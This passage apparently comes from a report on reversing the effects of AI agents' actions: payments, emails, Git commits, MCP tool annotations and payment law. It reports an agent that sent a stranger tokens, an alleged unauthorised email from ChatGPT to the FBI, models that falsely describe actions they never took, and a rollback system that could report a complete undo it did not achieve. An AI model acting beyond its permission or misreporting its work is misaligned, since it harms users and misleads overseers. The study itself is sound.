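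The sender often cannot list these consequences because its tool call returns only the immediate result. A reply confirming that the hosting service accepted the commit doesn't show which programs received a webhook or what they did next. It is also hard to trace a consequence back to the original action, since the steel supplier's purchase order probably won't refer to the email that prompted it. Some consequences come much later, such as when a program reads the day's changes overnight.

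A company can trace more of the chain when it owns the systems involved. It could attach an identifier to the push and have the build server and billing program log it. The trail would still end at the first outside company that didn't pass the identifier on.

### Four guarantees that need the tool's help

Trofimov and Novikov identify four guarantees that software on the agent's side cannot provide if the tools only accept calls. They derive these limits from their definitions and leave the formal proofs for later.

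An agent that doesn't know whether its call took effect cannot finish the job and also be sure it finished correctly. Repeating the call risks a duplicate, and assuming success risks a missing effect. Compensating risks refunding a payment that was never made, and giving up without compensating risks leaving an unwanted effect in place. Each of those four choices is wrong in one of the two possible cases, and the agent cannot tell which case it is in. Waiting avoids all four risks but leaves the job unfinished. The agent can escape this problem if the tool provides a way to check the outcome, such as a complete and up-to-date list of an account's payments, even if nobody designed the list for this purpose.

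Conflicts between irreversible actions also have no general repair. If two agents email the same customer different prices, the company cannot undo both emails and reapply them in the right order, as it could with prices posted on a web page that nobody had read yet. This limit follows almost directly from the meaning of "irreversible", and Trofimov and Novikov allow for solutions specific to the action. For example, the company could honor the lower price, which would settle the matter for the customer at some cost. Preventing the conflict requires ordering the two agents' actions before either email goes out.

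Compensation also cannot by itself reverse an outsider's reaction. A supplier who hears within minutes that the offer is withdrawn may cancel the steel order, but the agent cannot guarantee this because the decision is the supplier's. The only sure protection is to control who sees an effect and when, and none of the six agent systems that Trofimov and Novikov compared controls outside reactions. But some actions work only if others see them. An agent negotiating a price, for instance, has to make an offer to find out whether the other side will accept.

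A limit remains when several irreversible actions must either all happen or not happen at all. If an agent buys two non-refundable tickets from different companies, a failure after the first purchase can leave it with only one. After a temporary crash, the agent can restart and buy the second ticket, provided the seller recognizes repeated requests. Garcia-Molina and Salem call this forward recovery, and it needs no compensation if every step eventually succeeds. It fails if the second seller has no tickets left. To avoid ending up with one ticket, the agent would need both sellers to reserve a ticket first and complete the sale only when told to, and it cannot make them offer this.

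### What tools declare about their effects

An agent could plan around these limits if each tool came with a description of its effects and how to offset them. Agents use many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to find and call tools on outside servers. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month by July 2026.

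MCP lets a server describe each tool with four yes-or-no annotations: whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes may be destructive, whether repeating the same call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. If a server leaves one out, the agent's software should assume the riskier answer. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog calls the annotations hints, because a server could label a tool read-only and have it delete files anyway.

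Trofimov and Novikov measured how servers use these hints. On July 27, 2026, they copied the official MCP registry, which listed 18,688 distinct servers, and contacted the 9,234 that had a remote address. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. They read the tools' descriptions but didn't call any of them.

A single publisher, Pipeworx, accounted for 44,227 of the tools, or 45%, and had filled in all four hints on every one. Leaving it out changes the results considerably:

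| Share of tools | All publishers | Without Pipeworx |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| Marked read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat and open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% |
| Can change data and has a "destructive" hint, set to yes or no | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Marked as destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The figures without Pipeworx are a better guide to what a typical publisher does. Nearly half of the tools outside Pipeworx have no hints. The "destructive" hint is less common than it looks, because servers often set it on read-only tools, where it has no meaning. The census leaves out servers that run on a user's own machine and those the researchers couldn't reach, where the proportions may differ. It also doesn't show how the tools behave, and some may recognize repeated requests without declaring it.

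The four hints are yes-or-no values, so they can't describe how to compensate for an action. To cancel a flight, an agent needs the name of the cancellation tool and the booking reference, and it should also know the deadline, the fee and which effects will remain afterward. The hints were meant mostly to help software decide whether to ask the user before a call. The Model Context Protocol maintainers argue that an annotation that is useful only when it is true is effectively a contract, and that contracts belong in the systems that enforce rules. A promise that a booking can be canceled seems to be a contract in this sense.

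Perera and colleagues added their own annotation, `x-compensation-tool`, which names the tool that reverses another. A `book_flight` tool, for example, can point to `cancel_flight`. If the developer hasn't specified where to find the booking reference, a language model works it out from the earlier calls. The annotation doesn't cover deadlines or fees, and other agents' software will ignore it unless its developers add support.

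RAC also treats a tool as having no side effects if it cannot find a compensating tool. The RAC paper calls this a simplification, but it means the riskiest tools are treated as harmless. An email tool has no compensating tool because nobody can unsend a message, so RAC would skip it and could report a complete rollback with the email still in the customer's inbox. If RAC reported such a tool as "cannot compensate", the operator would at least know where to look.

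Better annotations would still depend on someone judging each tool correctly. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 MCP tools into five classes, from those that change nothing to those whose effects nobody can reverse. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. The new ratings matched the originals for only 75 of 148 tools. Some disagreements were about whether to count outsiders who might see a change, and others were about who could reverse it.

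## Can an executed payment be taken back?

A payer's chances of getting money back depend on the type of payment and how far it has progressed. A merchant can cancel a card payment within hours at little cost, and the payer's bank may be able to force the money back months later. Seconds after sending an instant bank transfer, the payer usually needs the recipient's cooperation to get the money back.

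### From authorization to settlement

A card payment goes through three stages. At authorization, the merchant asks the bank that issued the card to approve the payment, and the bank sets the money aside. At clearing, the merchant's bank sends the final details through the card network, which works out what each bank owes. At settlement, the banks pay each other, often a day or more after the purchase.

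There are four main ways to undo a payment:

- A void cancels a card payment before clearing. The issuing bank releases the money it set aside, and none of it reaches the merchant.
- A refund is a new payment from the merchant to the payer.
- A reversal is a message that tells the banks to undo a payment. On a card it releases an authorization, while on some bank networks it is a second transfer in the opposite direction.
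- A dispute is a request from the payer to their own bank. If the bank accepts it, the bank can take the money back from the merchant's bank through the card network, which is a chargeback. The merchant can contest this with evidence.

Merchants control voids and refunds. A payer who cannot get either has to rely on a dispute, which not every type of payment offers.

### How final each type of payment is

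The table compares five types of payment in the United States. The Automated Clearing House (ACH) network processes bank transfers, such as salary and utility bill payments, in batches. Wires are individual transfers, often for large sums. Instant payments run at all hours over FedNow, which the Federal Reserve operates, or RTP, a private network. Stablecoins are digital tokens that their issuers try to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar.

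| Payment | When it becomes final | Who can reverse it | Grounds | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | After settlement, but a dispute can still return the money | The merchant, or the cardholder's bank through a chargeback | Any reason for a refund; listed reasons for a chargeback, such as fraud, non-delivery or double payment | 120 days for most Visa disputes |
| ACH | At settlement, within about two business days, subject to later returns | The sender's side through a reversal, or the receiving bank through a return | Duplicate, wrong amount, wrong recipient or certain date errors; unauthorized debits | Five banking days for a reversal; 60 days to return an unauthorized consumer debit |
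| Wire | When the receiving bank is paid | The receiving bank, if it agrees to a request | Mistakes such as a duplicate, wrong recipient or overpayment; unauthorized orders | No guaranteed period |
| Instant payment | Within seconds | The recipient's bank, usually with the recipient's agreement | The sender can request a return but cannot compel it | No guaranteed period |
| Stablecoin or other token | When the blockchain confirms it | The recipient; some issuers can also freeze tokens | The recipient's choice, or a legal order | No standard period |

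An ACH reversal is a second transfer that takes the money back from the recipient's account. It can fail even when the sender has good grounds and acts in time, because the recipient may have already emptied the account.

Stablecoins give the payer the least recourse. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, describes x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets an agent pay a website without human involvement. The payment settles at once, and neither side has a right to reverse it. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, but they generally do so only for courts or the police, so freezing is little help to a company that has paid an invoice twice.

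Agents may use these methods because they are cheap. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a US banking trade group, warns that agents looking for lower prices may move payments away from cards and lose the protections that card fees help fund. An operator can prevent this by choosing which payment methods the agent can use.

### A $500 invoice paid twice

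Suppose the billing agent paid its $500 invoice by card at 10:05. The rollback at 10:10 removed its record of the payment, and at 10:20 the restored agent paid again by instant transfer. An idempotency key would not have prevented the second payment, because the card processor and the bank are separate services and neither receives the other's requests. The supplier now has both payments or soon will.

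The company wants $500 back while leaving the invoice paid once. It has several options:

| Remedy | Supplier's consent | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier voids the card payment | Needed | Hours to a few days for the hold to clear |
| Supplier refunds the card payment | Needed | Several business days |
| Company disputes the card payment | Not needed, though the supplier can contest it | Weeks or months |
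| Supplier sends the instant transfer back | Needed | Seconds, once the supplier agrees |
| Supplier credits $500 to the next invoice | Needed | Until the next invoice |

Voiding the card payment is the cleanest remedy, but it is possible only until the payment clears. After that, if the supplier's card processor charges 2.9% plus 30 cents and keeps its fee on refunds, the supplier loses $14.80 when it refunds the full $500. Returning the instant transfer instead doesn't recover the card fee. A dispute is worse for the supplier because processors often add a fee for handling one.

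The credit is probably the best choice if the company buys from this supplier regularly, since no more money has to move. If the supplier refuses to cooperate, the company should dispute the card payment, because the instant transfer has no equivalent process. Visa has a dispute category for purchases the cardholder also paid for by other means. The company would need proof of both payments, which it can get from its bank statements.

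The company also has to avoid recovering the money twice. If the supplier issues a refund and the agent doesn't see it for several days, the agent might also open a dispute. If both succeed, the company would get $1,000 back, leaving the supplier with an unpaid invoice.

Outside the payment networks, the company may have a legal claim against the supplier. Courts generally let a payer recover money paid by mistake, though there are exceptions, such as when the recipient has relied on the payment in good faith. But a lawsuit over $500 would probably cost more than it recovered.

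### When the agent had permission to pay

Payment law protects people most when someone else uses their account without permission. An agent that pays in error usually had permission to use the account, so the dispute is over how it used that permission.

In the United States, Regulation E covers debit card, ACH and similar transfers from consumers' accounts. Under the regulation, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. A consumer's liability for such a transfer can be as low as $50 if they report it within two business days, but it rises if they report it later. The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorized.

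An exception applies when a consumer gives a card or login to another person, who then spends more than the consumer allowed. The consumer is liable for that spending until they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission. Lawmakers had friends and relatives in mind, and the Consumer Bankers Association considers it unclear whether giving credentials to an AI agent triggers the same exception.

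Lawyers emphasize different risks. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) says the law presumes that a transfer is authorized if the consumer gave the agent credentials, even when the agent exceeds what the consumer intended. FBT Gibbons takes a similar view of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. But Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that agent purchases could greatly increase banks' liability.

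The first reading seems to fit the text of the exception better, though the burden of proof gives banks reason to worry. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. A stolen login is an easier case, because the *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, treat a transfer that a thief makes with stolen credentials as unauthorized.

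A separate rule, Regulation Z, caps a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50. However, its test of authority is broader: a payment counts as authorized if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority can exist when the cardholder has merely led others to believe that the person may act. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. Cardholders have other grounds for a dispute, such as problems with the goods, so a credit card can still be the safer choice for a consumer's agent.

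Both rules mainly protect consumers, so they offer little help to the company with the billing agent. A business's rights depend on its contracts with its bank and on commercial law, which generally holds the business to a payment order that passed an agreed and reasonable security check. An agent using the company's own credentials would pass that check, so the company bears the loss unless the supplier returns the money or a card dispute succeeds.

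Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, which follow the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorized if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the payment provider. The provider usually bears the loss from an unauthorized payment unless the payer committed fraud or was grossly negligent. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that sells dispute software, identifies as unsettled whether a particular agent purchase fell within the customer's consent. If a customer told an agent to pay one invoice and it made two payments, the customer could argue that they never consented to the second. The bank could reply that it received two valid instructions.

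The UK Treasury asked in 2026 whether these rules should change for agents, but had not published its response by mid-November. The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would let consumers choose whether an agent must confirm every purchase, only some, or none. Chargeflow notes that consumers would keep their usual rights whichever setting they chose. The proposal doesn't cover financial services, so payment law would still determine who bears the loss from a mistaken transfer.

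### Mandates as evidence

Payment companies have tried to make these disputes easier to settle by recording what the user allowed. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for this purpose and donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group, in April 2026. AP2's main record is the mandate, a digitally signed statement of what an agent may buy or pay.

According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy particular items, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. If the user is present, they approve the exact purchase. Otherwise, the process works as follows:

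1. The user approves an "open" mandate with limits, such as a maximum price, and an expiration date.
2. The agent finds a purchase within those limits and signs a "closed" mandate for it.
3. The merchant and payment companies check the closed mandate against the limits in the open one.
4. The agent receives signed receipts showing whether they accepted or rejected it.

In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what the user approved and what the agent bought. This should help when an agent has bought the wrong item or overspent. They don't determine who should pay, because dispute resolution is outside AP2's scope.

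Mandates are less effective against duplicate payments, because a second $500 payment can satisfy the same limits as the first. Under AP2, agents are not supposed to present another open mandate until they have received a rejection of the previous one. But the shopping agent is responsible for following this rule, and after a rollback it may have no record of the first purchase. As with any single-use approval, the protection is reliable only if the service that accepts the mandate records its use. A short expiration time also helps, because the mandate may no longer be valid when the restored agent tries to use it.

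According to Chargeflow, Visa's rules of October 24, 2026 make the cardholder responsible for any action by an agent payment provider. The rule treats the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", as quoted in TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*. Visa also requires the agent's platform to obtain the cardholder's consent, follow their criteria and keep order confirmations available for at least 120 days.

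These rules add no separate dispute process for agents. TinyFish describes an agent that books the wrong flight within its $500 limit. The account is valid, the merchant did nothing wrong, and the public dispute guides from Visa and Mastercard have no category for an agent that misunderstood its instructions. Existing categories still apply, so the company could dispute its duplicate invoice payment without showing that its agent lacked authority.

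In *The next generation of commerce*, American Express promises to cover holders of its US credit cards when a registered agent's purchase deviates from what they approved. The customer would first have to try returning the purchase, and the company may reject claims based on vague requests such as "best". The published terms don't mention duplicates, though a second purchase would seem to deviate from an approval for only one.

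PYMNTS reports that a New York enforcement attorney told a banking conference in November 2026 that companies that supply AI agents should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. That would give the companies a reason to prevent errors, but someone would have to establish what the instructions were.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026, a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away a large amount of cryptocurrency by mistake. According to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, the developer Nik Pash had given the agent a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to turn this into $1 million. Strangers then created a token named after the agent, and the agent came to hold a large amount of it.

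Two days after Pash set up the wallet, a user on X asked the agent for 4 SOL, saying an uncle needed medical treatment. The agent sent about 52.4 million LOBSTAR tokens, roughly 5% of the total supply. *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (Whale Alert, 2026) values them at $441,788, but *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) puts the figure at about $250,000. Prices for such tokens change quickly, and selling so many at once would probably have lowered the price.

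Reports also disagree about the cause. Some observers suspected a misplaced decimal point. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) attributes the transfer to a session crash. By that account, the agent still had its wallet files but had lost track of its existing balance, so it mistook its entire holding for a recent purchase. If it is right, the crash caused the same kind of mismatch between the agent's memory and the world that a rollback can produce.

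The recipient sold some of the tokens for about $40,000. Solana has no process for reversing a confirmed transfer, so Pash could get the tokens back only if the recipient agreed to return them. There appears to be no report that the recipient did.

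## How are messages sent in error corrected?

The sender of a mistaken email can sometimes delete it before anyone opens it. Otherwise, the sender has to send a correction to the people who received the original.

### The handoff between mail servers

Mail servers everywhere use the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP) to send email to each other. The sending server transmits the addresses and the text, and the receiving server replies with success or an error. *RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008), which defines the protocol, calls the success reply a "formal handoff of responsibility for the message". After that reply, the receiving server must deliver the message or report that it couldn't. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2025), a draft replacement, keeps this rule.

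The sending server can abandon an email until the receiving server confirms acceptance. After that, SMTP has no command for recalling the message. The receiving server usually belongs to another organization and may already have relayed the message to a third server.

A success reply doesn't show that anyone has read the message, or even that it reached an inbox rather than a spam folder. The sender rarely finds out, so it is safest to assume people have read it.

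### Undo send and recall

The "undo send" button in many mail programs works by delaying the message. Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* lists delays of 5, 10, 20 and 30 seconds, and users can cancel the message until the delay they chose ends. After that, Gmail users cannot recall it, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. The billing agent's operator noticed the problem three minutes after the emails went out, which would have been too late even with Gmail's longest delay. The button is also meant for people using Gmail's own screens, so an agent that sends mail through a programming interface may have no delay unless its developer adds one.

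Recall deletes a message after delivery. Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service for organizations, can do this because it stores both the sender's mailbox and those of the sender's colleagues. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* describes the process:

1. The sender chooses to recall a message in Outlook, which generates a recall request.
2. Exchange Online intercepts the request and tries to delete the original from each recipient's mailbox. It deletes messages that people have already read too, unless an administrator has turned this off.
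3. The sender gets a link to a report showing the result for each recipient, usually within a few minutes.
4. Exchange Online keeps trying for up to 24 hours.

Recall doesn't remove copies that a recipient forwarded by hand. If a mailbox is under a litigation hold, which preserves its contents for a court case, the recalled message still appears in legal searches.

Until recently, recall worked only within one organization. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) announced that recall would start to work between organizations that use Exchange Online, beginning in mid-August. The feature is off by default, and a recall fails unless the recipient's organization has listed the sender's organization as trusted. Two partner companies might arrange this, but a billing company's 1,200 customers almost certainly won't, and many of them use other mail services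 anyway.

Recall succeeds much more often than it used to. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Exchange Online Rolls Out Improved Message Recall* (2023), Microsoft reported in 2019 that users tried to recall 800,000 messages a day and succeeded 40% of the time. In a later notice, reproduced by the technology site Petri, Microsoft said the current system's success rate within an organization is typically more than 95%. However, the old system recalled only unread messages, while the new one also deletes read messages and counts those as successes, so the 95% can include messages that recipients had already read.

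Deleting a message that someone has already read can confuse them. Neowin's *Microsoft announces new updates for message recall feature in Exchange Online* reports that some recipients were puzzled when a message they remembered disappeared. Administrators can now have Exchange Online notify recipients of a recall.

An agent that checks on its own recall could misread the result. Exchange's message trace, a log of what happened to each email, gives a recall request the status "Failed" whether or not the recall worked, because Exchange discards the request either way. The actual result is in a separate detail field.

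### Chat, text messages and push notifications

With other kinds of message, too, the sender's options depend mainly on who controls the recipient's copy.

| Message | What the sender can usually remove | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Chat in a shared workspace | The message itself, if the service and its administrator allow deletion | Whatever people have read, plus previews, exports and screenshots |
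| Text message (SMS) | Nothing after delivery | The text on the recipient's phone |
| Push notification from an app | The notification, if the phone is online and the app supports removal | Whatever people read on the screen before then |

Mistakes are easiest to correct in chat because everyone reads the same stored copy. Some phone messaging apps also let a sender delete a message from other people's phones within a limited time. A company that lets an agent post to a team chat but not send texts therefore has a better chance of correcting the agent's mistakes.

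### Stopping a mass mailing

Suppose an agent starts a mailing to 50,000 customers at 200 messages a second, and someone stops it after 60 seconds. If $N$ is the number of recipients, $r$ the sending rate and $t$ the time before the mailing stops, the number sent is

$$\min(N,\; r \times t) = \min(50{,}000,\; 200 \times 60) = 12{,}000$$

The other 38,000 customers get nothing. Each second of delay adds 200 people who need a correction. The full mailing would have taken 250 seconds, so an operator who took five minutes to notice the error would have been too late to stop any of it.

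The stop command has to go to whichever system is sending the messages. If the agent passed the whole list to an outside mailing service in one tool call, shutting down the agent or rolling it back does not stop the mailing, and the operator has to cancel the job at the service.

The 12,000 also need sorting, because sending a message doesn't guarantee that it arrived. A mailing service's log might show the following:

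| Result | Messages | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The receiving server accepted the message | 11,700 | Send a correction |
| The receiving server rejected it | 180 | Nothing |
| The sending server is waiting to try again | 100 | Cancel the message |
| The connection dropped before a reply | 20 | Send a correction if the error could do harm |

The last row shows the 20 people for whom the outcome is unknown. Some of them, but not all, received the false message. If it told them to pay money they don't owe, sending all 20 a correction is better than sending none, even though it may puzzle those who never got the original message.

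### What happens if the send log is rolled back too

The company can send a correction only if it knows who received the original message. If the send log is on the same machine as the agent, restoring that machine to a checkpoint from before the mailing also erases the log entries. The agent may then repeat the mailing, and the company has no list of recipients to send a correction to.

The company could send the correction to all 50,000 customers, but 38,000 of them (76%) never got the original. Some of those customers would search for the missing email or contact support, and the company would be telling them about a mistake they hadn't seen.

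A checkpoint taken during the mailing is more misleading. If the company restores one from 30 seconds in, the log lists 6,000 recipients and looks like a complete record of a mailing that stopped early. The company might then send only 6,000 corrections, leaving the other 6,000 people still believing the false message.

The mailing service's own log avoids both problems because it is outside the recovery boundary. The operator should download it before sending any correction. If the company's own mail server sends the messages, it should write its log to a separate machine.

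### The Hawaii missile alert

On January 13, 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency had sent it by mistake during a drill. A recorded message for the drill included the words "this is not a drill", and the officer at the alert terminal later stated that they had believed the threat was real. Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, presented the first findings of the inquiry by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator:

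| Time | Minutes after the alert | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07 | 0 | The officer sends the alert |
| 8:08 | 1 | The officer's own phone sounds the alarm |
| 8:10 | 3 | The agency's director and the US military's Pacific Command agree that there is no missile |
| 8:12 | 5 | The agency cancels further transmission |
| 8:20 | 13 | The agency posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter |
| 8:27 | 20 | Staff meet to discuss a correction through the alert systems |
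| 8:31 | 24 | An official starts writing it |
| 8:45 | 38 | The correction reaches phones, televisions and radios |

The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency knew within three minutes that its alert was false, but took another 35 minutes to tell everyone it had alarmed. Like stopping a mass mailing, cancelling the alert at 8:12 would have kept it from phones that hadn't received it yet, such as those of passengers getting off a plane (Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, 2018). Wiley notes that the cancellation didn't remove the alert from phones that had already displayed it or generate an "all clear" message.

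The agency had no plan for correcting a false alert. From 8:13 to 8:26, staff contacted county officials and broadcasters while calls from the public jammed the agency's phone lines. They then had to work out which type of alert to use for the correction, and called the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the national alert gateway, to check. Once they got through, they and FEMA agreed on the type within 45 seconds. Hawaii's governor couldn't share the correction on Twitter until 8:24 because he didn't know his password.

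The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented the false alert and the delay in correcting it. Hawaii was probably not the only state without a plan for corrections. In a later notice, the FCC noted that its rules for state alert plans didn't specify procedures for correcting false alerts. Hawaii's agency has since written a correction template and now requires two officers to approve every alert.

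A company whose agent can message thousands of people could prepare in the same way. It could write a template, decide who may approve a correction, and make sure that person can reach the mailing system without the agent.

### How people received the correction

*Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues) compares tweets from the 38 minutes before the Hawaii correction with those from the 38 minutes after it. It excludes retweets and quote tweets, leaving 5,880 tweets from the first period and 8,650 from the second. Before the correction, people tried to make sense of the alert, passed it on, asked whether it was real, and expressed fear.

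After the correction, people kept sharing information and expressing emotion, but three new themes appeared. Some people blamed the authorities, particularly for taking so long. Others wrote that they hadn't known how to take shelter, and some asked how they could trust the next alert. Fowlkes (2018), as head of the FCC's public safety bureau, also warned Congress in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* that the false alarm had damaged the credibility of later alerts.

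The tweets don't show how many people believed the correction, and there was no faster correction to compare it with. People also care much more about a missile than about a bill. But the complaints about the delay suggest that people judge a sender partly by how quickly it admits a mistake.

### Writing and sending a correction

The televised correction to Hawaii's missile alert began, "False Alarm. There is no missile threat to Hawaii." It gave the most important fact first and the explanation later.

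Email corrections need slightly more detail because the recipient may have several messages from the same sender. Suppose the billing agent sent customers an email titled "Payment overdue" that wrongly said they owed a $50 late fee. A good correction might read: "Our email at 10:07 today, 'Payment overdue', was wrong. You do not owe a late fee. If you have already paid it, we will refund you by Friday." "Please disregard our previous email" would leave customers to guess which email was wrong and whether they still owe anything.

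The subject line should make the correction clear to people who read nothing else. The message shouldn't ask customers to follow a link or enter card details, because two conflicting emails about money already look like a scam.

The company should send the correction as soon as it has the correct information, even if it doesn't yet know why the agent made the mistake. It is still worth taking a few minutes to have a second person check the text and the recipient list, because an error in either could mean sending another correction.

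The correction should also go through the channel that carried the error. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a Senate committee that the FCC would recommend this for false alerts, along with using other channels. Someone who got the alert by phone may never look at the agency's Twitter account. In the billing case, a reply in the same email thread puts the correction next to the original. The company can also remove the late fee from its payment page, which protects customers who don't open the correction.

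### When to stay silent or call instead

Some errors don't justify another message. If 12,000 people each spend 10 seconds reading a correction, it takes about 33 hours of their time in total, which is too much for a misspelled name or a duplicate newsletter. But if 1% of them would otherwise pay a $50 fee they don't owe, the correction saves 120 people a total of $6,000 and is clearly worth sending.

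A phone call is better than an email when a few recipients could lose a lot or are about to act on the mistaken message. A supplier ordering steel for a withdrawn offer, for example, may not check email until the afternoon. The company can use the send log to find such people and call them first, while everyone else gets the email.

Calls also suit cases where the text was correct but the recipients were wrong. Suppose an agent asks three competing suppliers for quotes in one email that shows all their addresses. Each supplier now knows who the others are, and no correction can change that. A group apology would only continue the shared thread, so the company should contact each supplier separately. If a misdirected email contains personal data, the law may require the company to report it.

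### The alleged email to the FBI

In September 2026, a Reddit user claimed that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from their connected Gmail account without being asked. According to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026), an X post with screenshots of the discussion had more than 8.2 million views, but nobody had verified the screenshots and there was no independent evidence of the email. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) also presented the incident as the user's claim.

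Even genuine screenshots would be weak evidence, because a language model can describe sending an email that it never sent. A copy in the account's Sent folder would be stronger evidence, and a mail server's record that the FBI's server accepted the message would be stronger still.

If the email did go out, the user couldn't have recalled it once Gmail's short delay for undoing a send had passed. They could only write to the FBI and explain that software had sent the message. Before writing, they would need to check the Sent folder, because if ChatGPT had falsely claimed to send the email, the FBI would first hear of it from the user.

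## Why do pushed commits survive a force-push or a deleted repository?

At 10:03 the billing agent pushed a commit containing a secret key to a code-hosting service. Developers who notice such a mistake often try to delete the commit or the whole repository. Either step removes the commit from the project's visible history, but the hosting service may keep it, and other people may have copies.

### How Git stores a commit

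Git stores a project as objects. A blob holds the contents of one file, a tree lists the files and folders in a directory, and a commit describes one version of the whole project. According to Git's documentation, a commit contains the ID of the project's top-level tree, the ID of its parent (the commit before it), the author's name, the time and a message.

An object's ID is a hash, a number that a fixed formula computes from the object's contents. Git usually writes it as 40 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f). Changing one character of the contents gives a different hash, so nobody can edit a commit and keep its ID. When a developer "amends" a commit, Git creates a new one and leaves the old one unchanged.

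A branch is a name that points to a commit. When a developer adds a commit, Git moves the branch to it. To show the branch's history, Git starts at that commit and follows the parent IDs backward. An object is reachable if Git can find it this way from any branch, tag or other reference.

Git's cleanup process, called garbage collection, can delete only unreachable objects. On a developer's own machine, Git by default keeps unreachable objects until they are two weeks old. It also keeps a local log, called the reflog, of where each branch has pointed, and won't delete a commit that the log still lists.

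GitHub, the most widely used code-hosting service, normally leaves unreachable data in place, according to its *Scaling Git's garbage collection* (2022). It occasionally removes some, usually to get rid of passwords or other sensitive data. Deletion is risky because the repository can become corrupt if somebody pushes work that builds on an old object while the server is deleting it. When GitHub cleaned up its own main codebase, the number of objects in each copy fell from nearly 60 million to 11.8 million.

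### A force-push with four commits

Suppose the billing project has four commits, A, B, C and D, and the agent added the key in D. The operator could push a fifth commit, E, that deletes the key from the file, but anyone could still open D in the history. So the operator moves the local branch back to C and pushes that instead.

Git normally rejects a push that would drop commit D from the branch, because D might be a colleague's work. A force-push overrides this check.

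| Moment | The branch points to | History in a new clone | Commits on the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the agent's push | D | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| If the operator adds a correcting commit | E | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D, E |
| If the operator force-pushes instead | C | A, B, C | A, B, C, D |

The force-push moves the branch but deletes nothing. D is now a dangling commit, which means no branch or tag leads to it. An operator who checks by making a new clone will see a history without D.

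The security researcher Sharon Brizinov demonstrated this with a made-up password in *How I Scanned all of GitHub’s “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets*. After a force-push to remove the password, a new clone contained no trace of it, but the commit still opened at its old GitHub address, with a notice that it belonged to no branch. Other hosts behave similarly. Atlassian's *What to do if you've committed sensitive data* warns Bitbucket users that the unwanted commits probably still exist after a force-push and tells them to ask support to delete them.

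### Where copies remain

The host's own storage is only one of the places where D, or information about it, can survive.

| Place | What it may hold | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Clones | The full history up to the last download | Each person who has a clone |
| Forks | The commit, through storage shared with the original | The forks' owners and the host |
| Pull requests | A reference that keeps the commit reachable | The host |
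| Cached pages | The commit's web page | The host |
| Public event logs | The commit's hash, but not its files | Whoever runs the log |
| Build logs and build output | Anything the build printed or packaged | Whoever runs the build system |
| Independent archives | The repository as it was when the archive copied it | The archive and each of its mirrors |

A pull request is a proposal to merge one branch into another. GitHub keeps its own references to the commits in each pull request, and users cannot overwrite those references. If the agent opened a pull request containing commit D, the commit stays reachable even after a force-push removes it from the agent's branch.

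A fork is a copy of a repository under another account. GitHub stores a repository and its forks as one network with shared data, though each fork has its own branches. According to GitHub's *Forks*, a commit pushed to any public repository in the network can be accessible from the others. A fork can therefore give access to D even if the fork's owner never downloaded D.

In continuous integration, a build server runs after every push. It might print the key in its log or copy it into the finished program. Truffle Security, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, has published reports on its blog, *The Dig*, of secrets in public build logs and a leaked token in a public build artifact. A force-push does not change the logs or the artifacts.

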